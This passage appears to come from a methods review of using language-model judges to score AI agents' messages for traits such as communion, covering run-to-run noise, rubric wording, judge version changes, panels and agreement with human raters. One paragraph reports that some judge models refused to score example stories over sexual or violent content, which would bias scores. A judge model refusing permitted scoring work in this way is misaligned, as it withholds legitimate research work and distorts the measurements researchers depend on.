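Researchers don't know the variances in advance, so the practical version, called ROBIN-HOOD, starts by scoring every message the same number of times. It then applies the rule using deliberately high variance estimates, which fall as scores accumulate. To test it, Saha and colleagues collected 30 ratings for each of 1,000 chatbot replies from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, on helpfulness, correctness, complexity and verbosity. They simulated each new call by drawing one of the 30 ratings at random.

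With 50,000 calls, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error on GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness ratings was 0.265, compared with 0.413 for equal repeats, where every reply gets the same number of calls. Equal repeats still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 calls. Saha and colleagues conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many calls as equal repeats. That holds in four of their eight combinations of model and rated quality. In the other four, ROBIN-HOOD's error at 50,000 calls was 0.02 to 0.06 higher than that of equal repeats at 100,000.

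The method suits large budgets, because its initial round took about 20 calls per reply. For 1,440 messages and one quality, that round alone would cost about $75 at the prices used earlier. A shorter initial round is risky. When Saha and colleagues cut it to about 11 calls per reply, the method's advantage was gone by 50,000 calls. With only three calls, a judge that gives a message a 3 in 80% of runs would return three 3s about half the time, and the message's score would look more certain than it is.

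The rule also doesn't make an agent's average score more precise. In the example, the average over all three messages has a standard error of 0.105 under either plan, because the first message loses as much precision as the third gains. Dividing the calls in proportion to σ instead of σ², as Neyman allocation does, would lower the standard error to 0.100.

### Rewording the rubric

Small changes in wording have a modest effect on many judges. In Xie and Alanwar's batching experiments, trivial edits changed 4–8% of decisions. Zhang and Yang found a more extreme case in Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of research proposals the same score. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the standard deviation of the model's scores on a set of test proposals rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The same rewording made no difference to the previous version, Mistral Small 3.1.

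A more thorough rewrite of the rubric can bring judges closer together. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how well chatbots give emotional support. Rewriting a rubric so that judges counted things instead of forming an impression cut the spread between strong judges' scores by 85%, and those judges agreed exactly in 19 of 20 cases. The rewrite barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, which suggests that some disagreement comes from a judge's limited ability and not from a vague rubric.

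However, a rubric that asks judges to count something can measure the wrong thing. For example, a communion rubric could ask how many facts about the recipient's situation a message mentions. Judges would agree on the number, but a complaint listing five of a colleague's mistakes would score higher than a short offer of help.

### Replacing the judge

On scales from 1 to 10, Huang and colleagues also found noise of 0.095 when one judge scored the same conversation twice and 1.439 between different judges, about 15 times as much. The two kinds of noise were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. A judge can therefore repeatedly give the same score where another judge would give a quite different one, and rerunning the first judge does not reveal the disagreement.

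Judges also rank chatbots differently. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means the rankings are identical. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari's Gemini judge had a τ of 0.42 to 0.64 with the two Sonnet judges, so it ordered 18–29% of the pairs of chatbots differently from them. Some answers hit a length limit, which may have affected these figures. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of about five of the 45 pairs.

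A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily a better one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on four sets of judgments with known labels. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear improvement, and only on two of the four sets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, and no judge was best on all four sets.

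Newer judges are not always stricter, either. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same 220 to 300 research proposals.

| Change of judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Kendall's τ between old and new | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
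| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this turnover would have happened without a change of version, because the same version picks a somewhat different top 30% on a second run. Changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of Qwen's turnover therefore came from variation between runs, which averaging several runs would have reduced.

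Gemma's average score shifted little, possibly not at all, because two larger changes mostly cancelled out. The new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and strong proposals 0.43 higher. Mistral's new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, but its scores no longer distinguished between them. On code reviews, it still scored good work above bad, so a test that used only code reviews would have missed the failure.

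### Tracking an agent over months

A change of judge can easily look like a change in the agent. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, scores on a test set of 48 proposals fell by 0.45 standard deviations. The example agent's communion scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so a shift of that size would lower its average by about 0.46 points. That is about eight times the standard error of 0.055, and the agent would appear to become colder on a chart of monthly averages.

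The researcher should therefore fix the exact version of the judge, using a dated model name where the provider offers one, and save the prompt and settings. This works only until the provider withdraws the model, as happened to an older Gemini version that Ayyagari had planned to test. So the researcher also needs a set of messages that every judge scores. The current judge should score this set at least twice at the start, because nobody can measure its repeat noise once the model is withdrawn.

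When the judge changes, the new one scores the common set before it scores anything else. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, which would cost around 50 cents at the example's prices. It asks three questions in order:

1. Has the new judge stopped telling messages apart? If more than half of its scores have the same value, or it barely separates good examples from bad ones, the researcher shouldn't use it.
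2. Has the order changed by more than it does when either version scores the set twice? If so, the researcher should rescore the old messages with the new judge or keep the old judge.
3. Has only the level changed? If so, the researcher can use the common set to convert old scores to the new scale.

Zhang and Yang settled on these thresholds after seeing some of their results, so they are only a starting point. A judge's measured shift also depends on which messages it scores. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the test set but 0.73 stricter on the full pool, while Gemma's shift was larger on the test set than on the pool. A common set drawn from the agents' ordinary output, including some messages of each kind, is safer than one made up of clear examples.

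Conversion also leaves errors in individual scores. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put a third of the proposals on different sides of the cutoff before conversion, and still did so for 19% afterward. Scoring the example's monthly sample costs $22, so rescoring a whole year would cost about $270. A researcher who has kept the messages and their context should usually rescore them instead of converting.

### What a panel of judges adds

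The closest evidence on personality comes from Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*. They told seven models to play a person with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no persona. Each model wrote about a working day. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro), who were not shown the persona, then filled in a 12-item questionnaire about the writer, scored from 0 to 36. Across 3,473 narratives, the intraclass correlation between the judges' scores was 0.90.

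Agreement was lower in conversations. In a second experiment, the models chatted for 18 turns with a neutral partner, and the judges rated the conversation up to each of three points. The ICC fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. The 95% intervals are wide (0.51–0.92 at turn 6 and 0.32–0.84 at turn 18), so the true decline could be much smaller or larger.

An ICC can fall because the conversations became more alike, even if the judges stayed equally consistent. This probably explains some of the decline, since between turns 6 and 18 ratings of the high-symptom personas fell by 3.5 points on average, while those of the low-symptom personas barely changed. To explain all of it, the spread between conversations would have had to shrink by about a third.

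The same caution applies to the ICC of 0.90 for narratives. The assigned persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the ratings, and agents doing ordinary work are unlikely to differ as much as people with severe symptoms differ from people with almost none. If the judges disagreed by the same amount but the standard deviation between narratives were half as large, the ICC would be 0.69.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also had five psychologists rate 20 of the narratives on the same questionnaire without knowing the personas. The ICC was 0.92 among the psychologists and 0.87 among the judges. Between the two groups' average ratings it was 0.95, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the judges recognised the personas in the narratives. But the psychologists didn't rate any of the long conversations, where the judges agreed least.

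Adding votes helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues had each judge vote several times on the same comparison, at a temperature of 0.7 so that its answers could vary. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 on one set of comparisons, because a model that got a comparison wrong once usually got it wrong every time. Five votes whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent votes, by the formula for messages from the same thread. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

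When Yang and colleagues let two judges debate, accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. But their program recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and didn't save the original text, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate. Ayyagari had a similar problem in a pilot, where about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable until he made it reply in a fixed format. Researchers who compare judges should therefore save every raw reply and count the unreadable ones separately.

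A panel can be large enough to give a stable score and still miss much of what is wrong with an agent. In Jung and Na's study of 32 judge agents with personas, a panel of eight reached 82% of the full panel's reliability but found only 42% of the distinct issues. The number of issues grew roughly as

issues found = 7.8 × *N*^0.69

where *N* is the number of judges. Doubling the panel therefore turned up about 61% more issues, even after the average score had settled. The personas weren't responsible for this pattern, since 32 identical agents without personas produced almost the same curve, with an exponent of 0.67.

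Nobody checked that the issues were real, and the exponent ranged from 0.47 to 0.90 depending on how similar two remarks had to be to count as one issue. Each judge also held its own conversation, so it could see behaviour that the others didn't. Judges that all read the same message have less to discover. A few judges may be enough to estimate the average communion score for an agent's log, but finding rare behaviour, such as mocking a colleague once a month, requires covering more of the log.

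### Replication instead of a human standard

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing it with people. Huang and colleagues argue that this breaks down for qualities such as good emotional support, because people's ratings correlate with one another at only about 0.45. They propose to trust an instrument if it passes three tests, which they call certificates:

- Reliability: judges from different model families agree on how the models rank.
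- Replication: a finding from the main judge also appears with judges from other families.
- Historical calibration: the scores recover a known order of less and more capable models released up to 17 months apart.

Their instrument passed all three. Five judges agreed at 0.47 to 0.63 individually and at about 0.84 as a group, which Huang and colleagues compared with the human figure of 0.45. This comparison favors the judges because averaging several raters increases reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two people agree at 0.45, the average of five people has a reliability of about 0.80.

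Replication with other judges supported the direction of the findings better than their size. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on holding back advice when someone only wants to be heard. Telling GPT-5 to listen first raised its score by 3.46 points according to the main judge, but by only 1.67 and 1.50 according to two others. A study using only the main judge would have reported an effect about twice as large as the others found.

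The main objection is that judges from different companies may still share errors, because they were trained on much of the same text and in similar ways. Huang and colleagues applied their rubric to real support conversations between people. The main judge agreed with three others at 0.75 to 0.85, but the judges' scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied ratings better. The participants' ratings may have been noisy, or the judges may all apply a standard of good support that differs from the participants'.

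The certificates don't resolve this. The first two rely on the same five judges, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The third uses outside information, but a judge that preferred polished prose might also rank more capable models higher. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) used five judges to score how well models predict a person's reactions, and listed dependence on language models as a class among the limitations that no robustness check resolves. Replication with judges from several families is therefore more useful for rejecting an instrument, when the judges rank the agents differently, than for approving one.

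*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) suggests a further test. A valid judge should change its score when an edit alters the quality being scored, even if the edit is small, and should otherwise keep it. For example, a researcher could change the reply "I copied all 212 rows into a new one and checked them" to "You could copy all 212 rows into a new one and check them." The wording and length barely change, but the writer no longer does the work, so the communion score should fall from 5 to 3 or lower. People who disagree about whether a message deserves a 3 or a 4 can still agree on which of these two replies is more helpful. If every judge on the panel gives both replies a 5, their agreement is evidence of a shared error.

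## How closely judges agree with human raters

Judges that agree with one another can all make the same error, so researchers also compare their scores with people's. Agreement varies widely. One judge's ratings of veterans' accounts of leaving the military had an intraclass correlation of 0.95 with the average of ten experts' ratings. The figure was as low as 0.12 between three judges and a group of online raters who scored chatbots' answers to everyday questions. These figures depend heavily on how well the human raters agreed with one another and on how many ratings the researchers averaged.

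### Twenty-five models, three judges and 151 people

The most relevant study for scoring agents is Contreras's, which found that 25 models' self-reports barely matched their behaviour. To measure this behaviour, he wrote 20 casual user prompts, such as a request for restaurant recommendations that invites an opinion without requiring one. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 2,500 answers in total.

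Raters scored each answer on five qualities that came from a statistical analysis of the self-reports. For each quality, they marked how much they agreed with one statement on a five-point scale. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with them. Deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment, and guardedness means caution and refusal. Boldness combines originality with confidence, and verbosity covers unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers.

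Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the answers in March 2026, with four worked examples in the prompt. No judge rated a model from its own company. In April, 151 people from the recruitment site Prolific rated 300 of the answers after two practice items. They gave 906 ratings, about three per answer.

| Quality | People with people (ICC) | Judges with judges (correlation) | Judges with people, single answers (ICC) | Judges with people, model averages (correlation) |
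|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The human reliability figures are for the average of about three people's ratings of an answer. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one person's rating would have a reliability of only about 0.20 for guardedness and 0.07 for responsiveness. The figures for single answers may also slightly overstate how well the judges agree with human raters, because Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover the full range of judge scores. A random sample would probably contain more middling answers, which are harder to tell apart.

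People and judges both had trouble rating deference. Contreras suggests that whether an answer counts as deferential depends on unstated norms of conversation, which may differ from judge to judge. If so, a better judge wouldn't help much, and the definition of deference needs more work.

Ranking the five qualities by how well the judges agree with one another gives the same order as ranking them by how well the judges agree with people on single answers. Five qualities are too few to establish a rule, but a researcher can check whether judges agree with one another without hiring human raters, and strong disagreement is a reason to doubt that any of the judges will match human raters.

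### Why averages agree more closely than single answers

The judges' average scores for each model have a mean correlation of 0.51 with people's average scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the judges and people would put about two-thirds of model pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. This agreement is modest, but for boldness and deference it is much higher than the agreement on single answers.

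Average scores agree better than individual scores because they contain less random error. A model's average human score is based on about 37 ratings, and its average judge score is based on 100 answers.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the variance of a person's ratings of agents' messages is 1. Real differences between agents account for 0.1, real differences between messages from the same agent for 0.3, and random noise for 0.6. The judge's ratings have the same three parts, but its noise is unrelated to the person's. The two raters share only the real differences, so their scores for single messages correlate at 0.4. If both rate the same 12 messages from each agent, the averages correlate at

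(0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 12) ÷ (0.1 + 0.3 ÷ 12 + 0.6 ÷ 12) = 0.71

Suppose instead that 0.1 of the judge's 0.6 is a constant bias for or against each agent's style, which averaging doesn't remove. Scores for single messages still correlate at 0.4, but the averages correlate at only 0.58. As the number of messages grows, the correlation between averages approaches 0.71 instead of 1.

Two judges can therefore agree with people equally well on single messages but differ in how well they rank agents. To find out which judge ranks agents better, a researcher has to compare each agent's average score from the judge with its average score from people. This requires human labels for many agents, because even two hundred labelled messages from one agent wouldn't show how well a judge ranks agents.

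The correlations are imprecise even with 25 models. For responsiveness, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.59 runs from 0.06 to 0.86, and for deference the interval includes zero. The correlations also depend on which answers go into the averages. When Contreras used judge scores only for the 300 answers that people had rated, most of the correlations rose, and they ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness. One likely reason for the rise is that both sets of raters were then reading the same answers, so an unusually cautious answer raised both averages.

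### How human disagreement limits a judge

Human ratings that contain noise put a ceiling on any judge's agreement with them. Imagine a perfect judge that always gives the average score an endless panel of similar raters would give. Its correlation with the ratings that researchers actually collected would be

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the human scores)

For guardedness on single answers, the ceiling on correlation with the human scores is √0.43, or 0.66. The judges' correlation was 0.60, close to that limit. For deference, the ceiling is 0.45 and the judges' correlation was 0.14. Noise in the human ratings explains part of that low correlation, but the judges also seem to have scored something different from what the raters called deference.

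The same reasoning applies to the model averages. Contreras estimated their reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's human ratings in half and comparing the two halves. The estimates were 0.62 for guardedness, 0.50 for boldness, 0.47 for responsiveness, and 0.31 for both deference and verbosity. Dividing the judges' correlations by the corresponding ceilings gives 0.80 for guardedness, 0.78 for boldness, 0.86 for responsiveness, 0.45 for deference, and 0.95 for verbosity. These figures estimate how well the judges would match a very large panel of similar people. They are rough because both the correlations and the reliabilities are uncertain with only 25 models, but they suggest that the original correlations for every trait except deference are low largely because of noise in the human ratings.

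Human disagreement can also make a judge look better than the people it is compared with. If *r* is the correlation between two people's ratings, and *q* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and one person's, then

correlation with the average of *k* people = *q* × √*k* ÷ √(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The table shows the result when any two people's ratings correlate at 0.50. The "ordinary" judge's ratings correlate at 0.50 with each person's, as another person's would.

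| Number of people averaged | Ordinary judge | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

A judge that is no better at the task than the human raters can correlate at 0.67 with the average of ten people's ratings, even though those people correlate at only 0.50 with each other. The judge's figure is higher because averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings. A fair test leaves out one person at a time and correlates that person's ratings, and the judge's, with the average of the others.

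Disagreement among human raters is sometimes more than noise, although all of the above treats it as noise. Suppose ten people rate the message "I'm so grateful to be on this journey with such a wonderful team." Five find it warm and give it a 5, and five find it hollow and give it a 1. A judge that gives it a 3 matches the average but agrees with none of the raters. For a quality such as communion, researchers should look at the spread of the human scores before averaging them.

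### Self-reports that match the judges

Responsiveness includes enthusiasm and rapport, so it is the closest of the five qualities to communion. It also produced the oddest result, because the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, even though the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other.

If all three measures reflected one underlying quality, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least about 0.31, but it was 0.18. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the correlations of the self-reports, the judges' ratings and the human ratings with that quality, all of them zero or above. Then the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings is *a* × *b*, the one between judges' and human ratings is *b* × *c*, and the one between self-reports and human ratings is *a* × *c*. The product of the first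 two, *a* × *b*² × *c*, can't be larger than *a* × *c* because *b* is at most 1, so *a* × *c* should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31.

This suggests that the judges' ratings and the self-reports share something that the human ratings lack. Length and formatting don't seem to account for it, since the correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for average answer length, formatting and exclamation marks. He suspects that training gives models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model would then describe itself in those terms, and a judge would give higher ratings to answers that fit them, whether or not people found the answers helpful.

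The evidence for this is weak, though. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 is statistically significant on its own (p = .04), but it wouldn't be after correcting for testing all five qualities. The shortfall from 0.31 could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval includes zero. An earlier version of the analysis rejected the hypothesis of a single underlying quality, but that result weakened after Contreras found and fixed some items that had been scored in the wrong direction. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the gap, but correcting for it raises the 0.18 only to 0.26.

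Though tentative, this result is a reason for caution about validating a judge against agents' self-reports. A researcher who compared only those two measures of warmth might see the correlation of 0.53 and conclude that both were sound. Only the human ratings cast doubt on that conclusion.

### Agency and communion in short messages

Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) tested communion more directly in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*. They were building a simulated patient for medical training that becomes friendlier or more domineering in response to the trainee, so they needed a judge that could score one message at a time. They tested several models as judges on 109 German messages of the kind patients and doctors write. Three experts with a background in psychology rated the same messages, with intraclass correlations of 0.60 for agency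 (the trait) and 0.58 for communion. The target score for each message was the median of the three experts' ratings.

Each judge gave a score from 0 to 10. The short prompt described only the two ends of the scale, and the long one also named the psychological theory and could include an example.

| Judge and prompt | Communion: within one point | Communion: average distance | Agency (the trait): within one point | Agency (the trait): average distance |
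|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, short | 52% | 1.46 | 33% | 2.72 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, long | 73% | 1.03 | 27% | 2.61 |
| GPT-4.1, short | 45% | 1.77 | 15% | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1, long | 69% | 1.09 | 25% | 2.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short | 42% | 1.98 | 73% | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, long | 57% | 1.52 | 52% | 1.96 |

GPT-4.1 mini with the long prompt was the best judge of communion but one of the worse judges of agency. It came within one point of the experts on 73% of messages for communion and 27% for agency. Llama did best on agency with the short prompt, and the longer prompt improved its communion scores but made its agency scores worse. A judge and prompt that work for one trait may not work for the other, even though psychologists treat the two as a pair.

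With the short prompt, GPT-4.1's agency scores came within one point of the human ratings 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A judge that picked whole numbers at random would come that close about a quarter of the time. Random errors rarely produce a result below chance, so GPT-4.1's scores were probably consistently too high or too low. If so, it might still have put the messages in roughly the right order, but accuracy and distance don't measure that.

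Small trained models did surprisingly well on agency but not on communion. Pielage and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write and label more than a thousand example sentences, then used them to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. On agency, its average distance from the experts was 1.56, much better than GPT-4.1's 2.83. On communion, the same method gave an average distance of 2.81, worse than any judge in the table.

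These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but some messages are also hard to score. Pielage and colleagues point out that real conversations are full of replies such as "Okay" and "No", which don't lean clearly either way on most traits. Their scale had no "not applicable" option, so the judges and experts had to score every message. Neither prompt described the scores between the two ends of the scale, so a judge had little guidance for choosing between a 6 and an 8.

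Using a newer model as the judge doesn't seem to be enough to ensure close agreement with human raters. On the bedtime stories, the judge, presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agreed poorly with the reviewers (a weighted kappa of 0.36 at best). The reviewers agreed well with one another, so noise in the human ratings can't be the main explanation, though it may have been for the online raters.

Muthukumarana and colleagues' task design may explain some of the gap. The reviewers and the judge scored each daughter-and-son pair from −2 (much more communion in the first story) to +2 (much more in the second). The prompts for the two stories were otherwise identical, so many of the differences were probably slight. In such cases, weighted kappa can be low even when the judge's scores are close to the reviewers'. If the reviewers' scores were all −1, 0 or +1, a judge that called every pair equal would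 never be more than one point off, but its kappa would be 0. A judge can therefore have a low kappa because it misses small differences, even if it rarely picks the wrong story.

The three reviewers were also very alike, all native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with a background in engineering. Similar people may agree partly because they share assumptions about what a warm story is like, and a judge could depart from those assumptions without being wrong. The definition of communion was also broad, covering honesty and fairness as well as kindness and cooperation. A judge that weighted these qualities differently from the reviewers would disagree with them on stories about, say, a brave child who tells the truth.

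### Better agreement on what people write

Judges have come much closer to experts when rating people's stories about their own lives. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures*, Galatzer-Levy, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied 106 US veterans who spoke for several minutes about returning to civilian life. Ten experts jointly defined "transition stress" and wrote a scale from 1 to 5 that described each score. They then independently rated 20 of the transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated all 106 using the same definition and scale.

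The judge's ratings correlated at 0.96 with the experts' average, and were off by about half a point on a typical transcript. The intraclass correlation is 0.95 for the average of the judge's score and the experts' score, and about 0.91 for the judge's score alone, which is still very high.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.96 with the experts' average, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.98. Pairs of experts correlated at 0.83 on average, but the fairer comparison is between one expert and the average of the other nine, which the formula above puts at about 0.90. The judge did about as well as a typical expert, and 20 transcripts are too few to show that it did better.

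Adding examples to the prompt didn't help. With one example the result was almost identical, and with five the intraclass correlation fell to 0.90. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because Galatzer-Levy and colleagues removed the example transcripts from the test, including one of the most stressful and one of the least stressful. The remaining transcripts were more alike and so harder to rank. But the typical error also rose, from 0.49 to 0.68 points, and a narrower range wouldn't cause that.

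The study also has evidence from outside the transcripts. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.70 with the veterans' own ratings of how difficult the transition had been, and at 0.34 to 0.42 with questionnaires on depression, post-traumatic stress, loneliness and trouble readjusting. Few judge studies have anything comparable. (The lead author works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes the judge.)

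None of this validates the judge's reading of communion. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues sorted the veterans into low-stress and high-stress groups, then had the model describe how the groups differed on themes that included agency and communion. In its descriptions, veterans with low stress talked about taking charge and finding new sources of support, while those with high stress talked about helplessness and profound isolation. But the model was summarizing whole groups instead of scoring each person on these themes, and the ten experts rated only stress. The researchers had also asked the model for differences between groups that its own scores had created. Since the definition of stress already included trouble with family and friends, the high-stress group would be expected to sound lonelier.

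Judges agreed less closely with human raters on a scale that requires more interpretation. In the Thematic Apperception Test, a person makes up stories about ambiguous pictures. Clinicians can score the stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, including emotional investment in relationships and the handling of aggression. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had models score 90 example stories from the scoring guidelines. Two to eight trained raters had already scored each story, and their scores had been averaged. The best four judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, had rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.68 with the human scores and an average error of about 0.6 points.

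Dzega and colleagues call this ability excellent, which seems generous. When the same judge scored the stories again, its new rankings correlated with its first at 0.81 to 0.89, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of its disagreement with the experts. The figures for agreement with the experts may even be a little high, because the researchers picked these four judges partly for how well they agreed with one another. The guidelines also date from 2011, so the models may have seen the stories and their scores in training.

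The four judges then scored 945 stories that 15 models had written about seven of the pictures. The models' overall averages ran from 5.1 to 6.7 out of 7. People did not rate any of these stories, so the only evidence that the scores are accurate comes from the examples in the guidelines. Relying on those examples is a large extrapolation, because the models' stories are bunched near the top of the scale. The judges scored the stories lowest on self-esteem, moral investment and the handling of aggression. Dzega and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models were avoiding hostile material or were unable to portray it well. Without human ratings, we also can't rule out that the judges misread how the models write about conflict.

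The researchers also had to drop two of the original 92 example stories because some models refused to score them, apparently over sexual or violent content. Refusals could bias a study of agents. If a judge refuses to score an agent's most hostile messages, that agent will get a higher average for communion.

### Whether good agreement carries over to agents

The veterans' stories had features that make agreement easier. Each one gave the judge minutes of speech about one subject, and the speakers often said outright how they felt. The veterans also differed greatly from one another, and the judge gave 14 of them the lowest score and 26 the highest. Agents' messages are usually shorter and more practical, and most are polite. If the veterans had differed half as much and the judge had made errors of the same size, the single-score intraclass correlation would have been about 0.72 instead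 of 0.91.

Who wrote the text may matter less than these features. Judges and psychologists agreed closely on the narratives that language models wrote while playing people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, where the personas were very different from each other. They also agreed closely on the value checklists for agents in Agent-ValueBench, where the raters looked for specific actions. Agreement was much worse on the bedtime stories and the everyday chatbot answers, which had neither advantage.

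Ordinary messages from agents probably resemble the chatbot answers most, so researchers scoring them for communion should expect moderate agreement with people at best on single messages. Agreement should be better on averages across messages if the judge has no constant bias for or against particular agents. The comparison is inexact because the chatbots answered strangers in one or two turns, while an agent may have worked with the same colleagues for weeks. A human rater who hasn't read the thread can also miss as much as the judge.

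Judges might agree more closely with human raters if the human rating were done more carefully. The online raters had only two practice items, whereas the trained coders who scored spouses' stories about lockdown reached an agreement of 0.76 for communion. Training raters makes higher agreement with a judge possible, but it also changes the standard the judge is compared against. Trained coders are the right raters for testing whether an agent's messages contain the themes in a psychologist's manual, but untrained readers are the right ones for testing whether colleagues would feel cared for, even though their ratings are noisier.

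None of these comparisons gives an agreement figure for meaning-making. The closest theme is in the veterans' study, where the model described the stories of veterans with low stress as "redemptive", meaning that hardship leads to something better. But that is a pattern in the plot, and a story can end well without the narrator learning anything from it. Trained coders agreed well on meaning-making in the lockdown stories, so noisy human ratings needn't prevent a good test. However, the survey had asked those writers to find meaning in their experiences. To test a judge on agents, people would have to rate notes such as "Compress large files before uploading", written to record a fix without anyone asking for a lesson.

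## Systematic errors that agreement does not reveal

Two judges can agree equally well with people and still give very different scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, but the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A proportional gap on a five-point communion scale would be about 0.9 points.

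Strictness is one of several errors that push scores in a consistent direction. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate.

### Length and style

A judge may take three friendly sentences as more evidence of care than one, even if the extra two add nothing. How often this happens probably depends on how much the rubric leaves to the judge's discretion. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that judges showed no length bias when they marked exam answers against a rubric, and that without one, scores rose and judges agreed less. But nearly all of the rubrics' benefit came from the official answer, which a communion rubric can't include.

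A researcher can measure how padding affects communion scores by adding a sentence with no caring content ("I wanted to give a quick update on where things stand") to each of 100 messages and having the judge score both versions. Suppose the longer versions score 0.2 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is then 0.06, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent that pads 80% of its messages would score 0.14 points above an otherwise identical agent that pads 10%. That gap is almost as large as the 0.15-point difference that the stratified sample of 120 messages can detect. The researcher can test warmth scores the same way by adding exclamation marks or the word "amazing" instead of a sentence.

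Telling the judge to ignore length may help, and the edited pairs show whether it did. Another remedy is to subtract the part of each score that length predicts. This can also remove real differences, because an agent that explains how it fixed a colleague's file has to write more than an agent that ignores the request.

Judges can also miss stylistic signs of the trait they are scoring. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness*, Jayakumar, Dash and Mukherjee (2025) had two GPT-4o mini agents explain Matthew Arnold's poem "Dover Beach", one prompted to be introverted and the other extroverted. The extroverted agent wrote longer answers and used emojis throughout. A Gemini judge labeled each answer "introvert" or "extrovert", and it called many of the extroverted agent's answers introverted despite these cues. The most common reason it gave for its labels was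 some version of "detailed explanation".

The judge seems to have responded to the task rather than the personality, since anyone explaining a Victorian poem will sound detailed and analytical. The two personalities also may not have differed much, because both prompts asked for a "friendly" expert. In a shared workspace, a judge might likewise score an agent that writes status reports as cold and one that welcomes newcomers as warm because their assignments differ. Comparing agents on the same kind of message reduces this error, but a researcher can't compare welcome messages if one agent never writes any.

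### Leniency

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli et al., 2026) introduces a prompt that makes a chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests more supportive. The judge, Qwen 3.5 397B, answered yes or no to whether each reply refused and whether it pointed to outside help. It also rated each reply from 1 to 5 for relevance and for psychological grounding, meaning the use of a recognizable strategy such as de-escalation.

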